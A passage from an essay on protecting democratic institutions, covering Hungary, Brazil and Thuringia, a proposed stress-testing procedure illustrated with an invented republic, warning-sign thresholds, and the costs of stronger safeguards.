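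Brazil's outcome depended partly on two commanders who refused to take part, and Hungary's partly on people losing their fear. Scheppele describes a Hungarian state that could punish critics by auditing their taxes or stopping their benefits. It probably lacked the staff to do this to everyone who attended a rally, but AI could remove that limit. Hungary's paper ballots and public counting would probably still work, though, as long as people from several parties did the counting.

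Political actors in Hungary's campaign spread AI-generated videos attacking their opponents, but nobody had exclusive access to AI. After somebody hinted that a sex tape of Magyar was coming, his supporters made so many fake images of politicians in bed that people would have struggled to recognise a real one. The tape never appeared. Fidesz politicians posted twice as much online as Tisza's, but Tisza's candidates reached two to three times as many people.

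### Running a stress test

Testing institutions in advance helps only if someone acts on the results. In 2023, researchers at Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, began to work out how an authoritarian party could use the existing rules in the German state of Thuringia. They warned that the rules for choosing the parliament's speaker were open to abuse, but the parliament didn't change them before the 2024 election. When the new parliament first met, its oldest member, from the far-right AfD, chaired the session and refused to let the other parties vote on changing the rules. The state's constitutional court ruled against him the next day.

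A parliament or court service could run a broader test like this. The procedure is a proposal, and nobody has validated it.

1. Choose an actor, something it wants and a date by which it wants it.
2. List the steps it would take and the people or systems it would need for each.
3. With every safeguard in place, record who would notice, who could act and how soon.
4. Remove one safeguard at a time and repeat.
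5. Remove together all the safeguards that share a supplier, a source of money or an appointing body.
6. Repeat the whole test on the assumption that software has replaced every official who might refuse or leak.

The people who would have to respond should take part in the tests, because those who write procedures are often too optimistic. If the plan relies on a judge being available on a Sunday, the organisers should check this by calling her on a Sunday.

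In the invented republic of Marenia, the interior ministry keeps the electoral roll. Suppose that 60 days before an election, the ministry's software starts wrongly removing 2,000 opposition supporters a day. Marenia now sends a letter to everyone it removes and gives parties a monthly copy of the roll. Its electoral commission can suspend removals, and its courts have an urgent procedure for election cases.

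| What fails | Who notices, and when | Who stops it, and when | Voters removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Voters, day 3 | Commission, day 5 | 10,000 |
| Letters to voters | Parties, day 30 | Commission, day 32 | 64,000 |
| Commission's power to suspend | Voters, day 3 | Court, day 13 | 26,000 |
| Court's urgent procedure | Voters, day 3 | Commission, day 5 | 10,000 |
| Both the commission's power and the urgent procedure | Voters, day 3 | Nobody in time | 120,000 |
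| AI supplier that sends the letters and copies the roll | Voters at the polls, day 60 | Nobody in time | 120,000 |

Marenia needs the urgent procedure even though removing it alone makes no difference, because if the commission also fails, 120,000 people lose their place on the roll. Testing every pair of safeguards takes much more work than testing each one alone, since ten safeguards make 45 pairs. It makes sense to start with pairs that share a weakness.

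The results would also help an attacker, so the organisers could publish the planned repairs and their deadlines but keep the most sensitive details confidential. Every major party should still see the full results, because otherwise a government could use the test to find weaknesses and leave them unrepaired.

### Warning signs and thresholds

A stress test shows where a safeguard is weak, and warning signs can show that someone has begun to exploit that weakness. Institutions should agree beforehand on the thresholds for acting on these signs, because after each small step it is tempting to wait for the next one. The thresholds below are starting points that each country would need to adjust.

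| Warning sign | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers that never end | Second renewal | A court reviews whether the emergency still exists |
| Interference in pending lawsuits | One case | Urgent challenge in the highest court |
| Office-holders extending their own terms | Any extension that applies to them | No effect until after the next election |
| Rushed constitutional change | Under 60 days for public comment | Independent opinion before the vote |
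| Empty posts in an oversight body | One more departure would stop it working | Another body fills the posts |
| One AI supplier for several checks | Two checks on the same actor | Test a replacement within three months |

Zimbabwe would have crossed the threshold on terms of office in July 2026, when its president signed an amendment that extended his own term and parliament's from five to seven years and moved the next election from 2028 to 2030. Pousadela (2026), in *The Legal Path to Autocracy*, notes that a military coup can get a country suspended from the African Union, but leaders who rewrite the rules have faced no penalty. Hungary's new government would also have crossed a threshold by allowing only five days for comment. That is reasonable, because warning signs are of little use if people apply them only to leaders they distrust.

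Some alarms will be false. If each of the six signs appeared by chance in 5% of years, independently of the others, at least one would appear in about 26% of years, but two or more in only 3%. A single sign should therefore usually lead to a modest response, such as a public inquiry, and two or more to a stronger one, such as recalling parliament or inviting foreign observers. Interference in a pending lawsuit deserves an urgent response even on its own, because the harm may soon be irreversible.

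### The costs of stronger safeguards

Every body that can block a bad law can also block a good one. If five bodies each independently veto a good law 10% of the time, the law has a 41% chance of failing. After Poland's voters chose a new parliament, a president from the opposing political camp stopped it from repairing the courts. In Hungary, laws that can be changed only by a two-thirds vote let a defeated party's policies outlast its majority.

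The best approach is to reserve absolute vetoes for the rules of political competition, such as elections and the independence of courts, and let other bodies only delay or inform. Britain does something like this. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, but it can veto a bill to extend parliament's life beyond five years. The drawbacks are that good reforms may have to wait and somebody has to decide which rules affect political competition.

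Safeguards that are hard to remove also stay in place after a government captures them. Staggered terms can slow that capture. If a court has 15 judges who each serve 12 years, with departures spread evenly, a government fills only five seats in a four-year term. It would need over six years to appoint a majority, so it would have to win another election. The constitution would also have to fix the number of judges, or a government could add seats as Fidesz did. Staggered terms would only have slowed Orbán, who won four elections in a row. They might also leave a new government with hostile judges for years.

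Emergencies are a harder problem, because a government facing an attack may not have time to consult anyone. The law can let it act first, as long as its emergency powers expire by default. In South Africa, a state of emergency lasts 21 days unless parliament extends it, which it can do for up to three months at a time. A simple majority can approve the first extension, but later ones need 60%. Orbán's two-thirds majority would have been enough to pass all his renewals under this rule. In a more evenly divided parliament, the opposition could block an extension while the emergency was still real, or demand favours for its votes. An emergency decree should also never be able to change election rules or close a court case.

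A safeguard can become dangerous even if no government captures it. In 2019 the president of Brazil's Supreme Court opened an inquiry into threats and false stories about the court and chose Justice Alexandre de Moraes to run it. The court was therefore the alleged victim, the investigator and the judge. Moraes ordered platforms to block accounts, and in 2024 he suspended the social network X in Brazil for more than a month after it defied his orders. His defenders say the court had to act because prosecutors wouldn't, and the later coup case makes that argument hard to dismiss. Even so, a less scrupulous judge could use the same powers against an elected opposition.

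Giving investigation and judgment to different bodies would reduce this danger but slow the response. Brazil's electoral court could deal with the police roadblocks within hours because it didn't need anyone else's approval. Legislators could keep much of that speed by letting one judge issue an order that expires after a few days unless a panel from another court confirms it.
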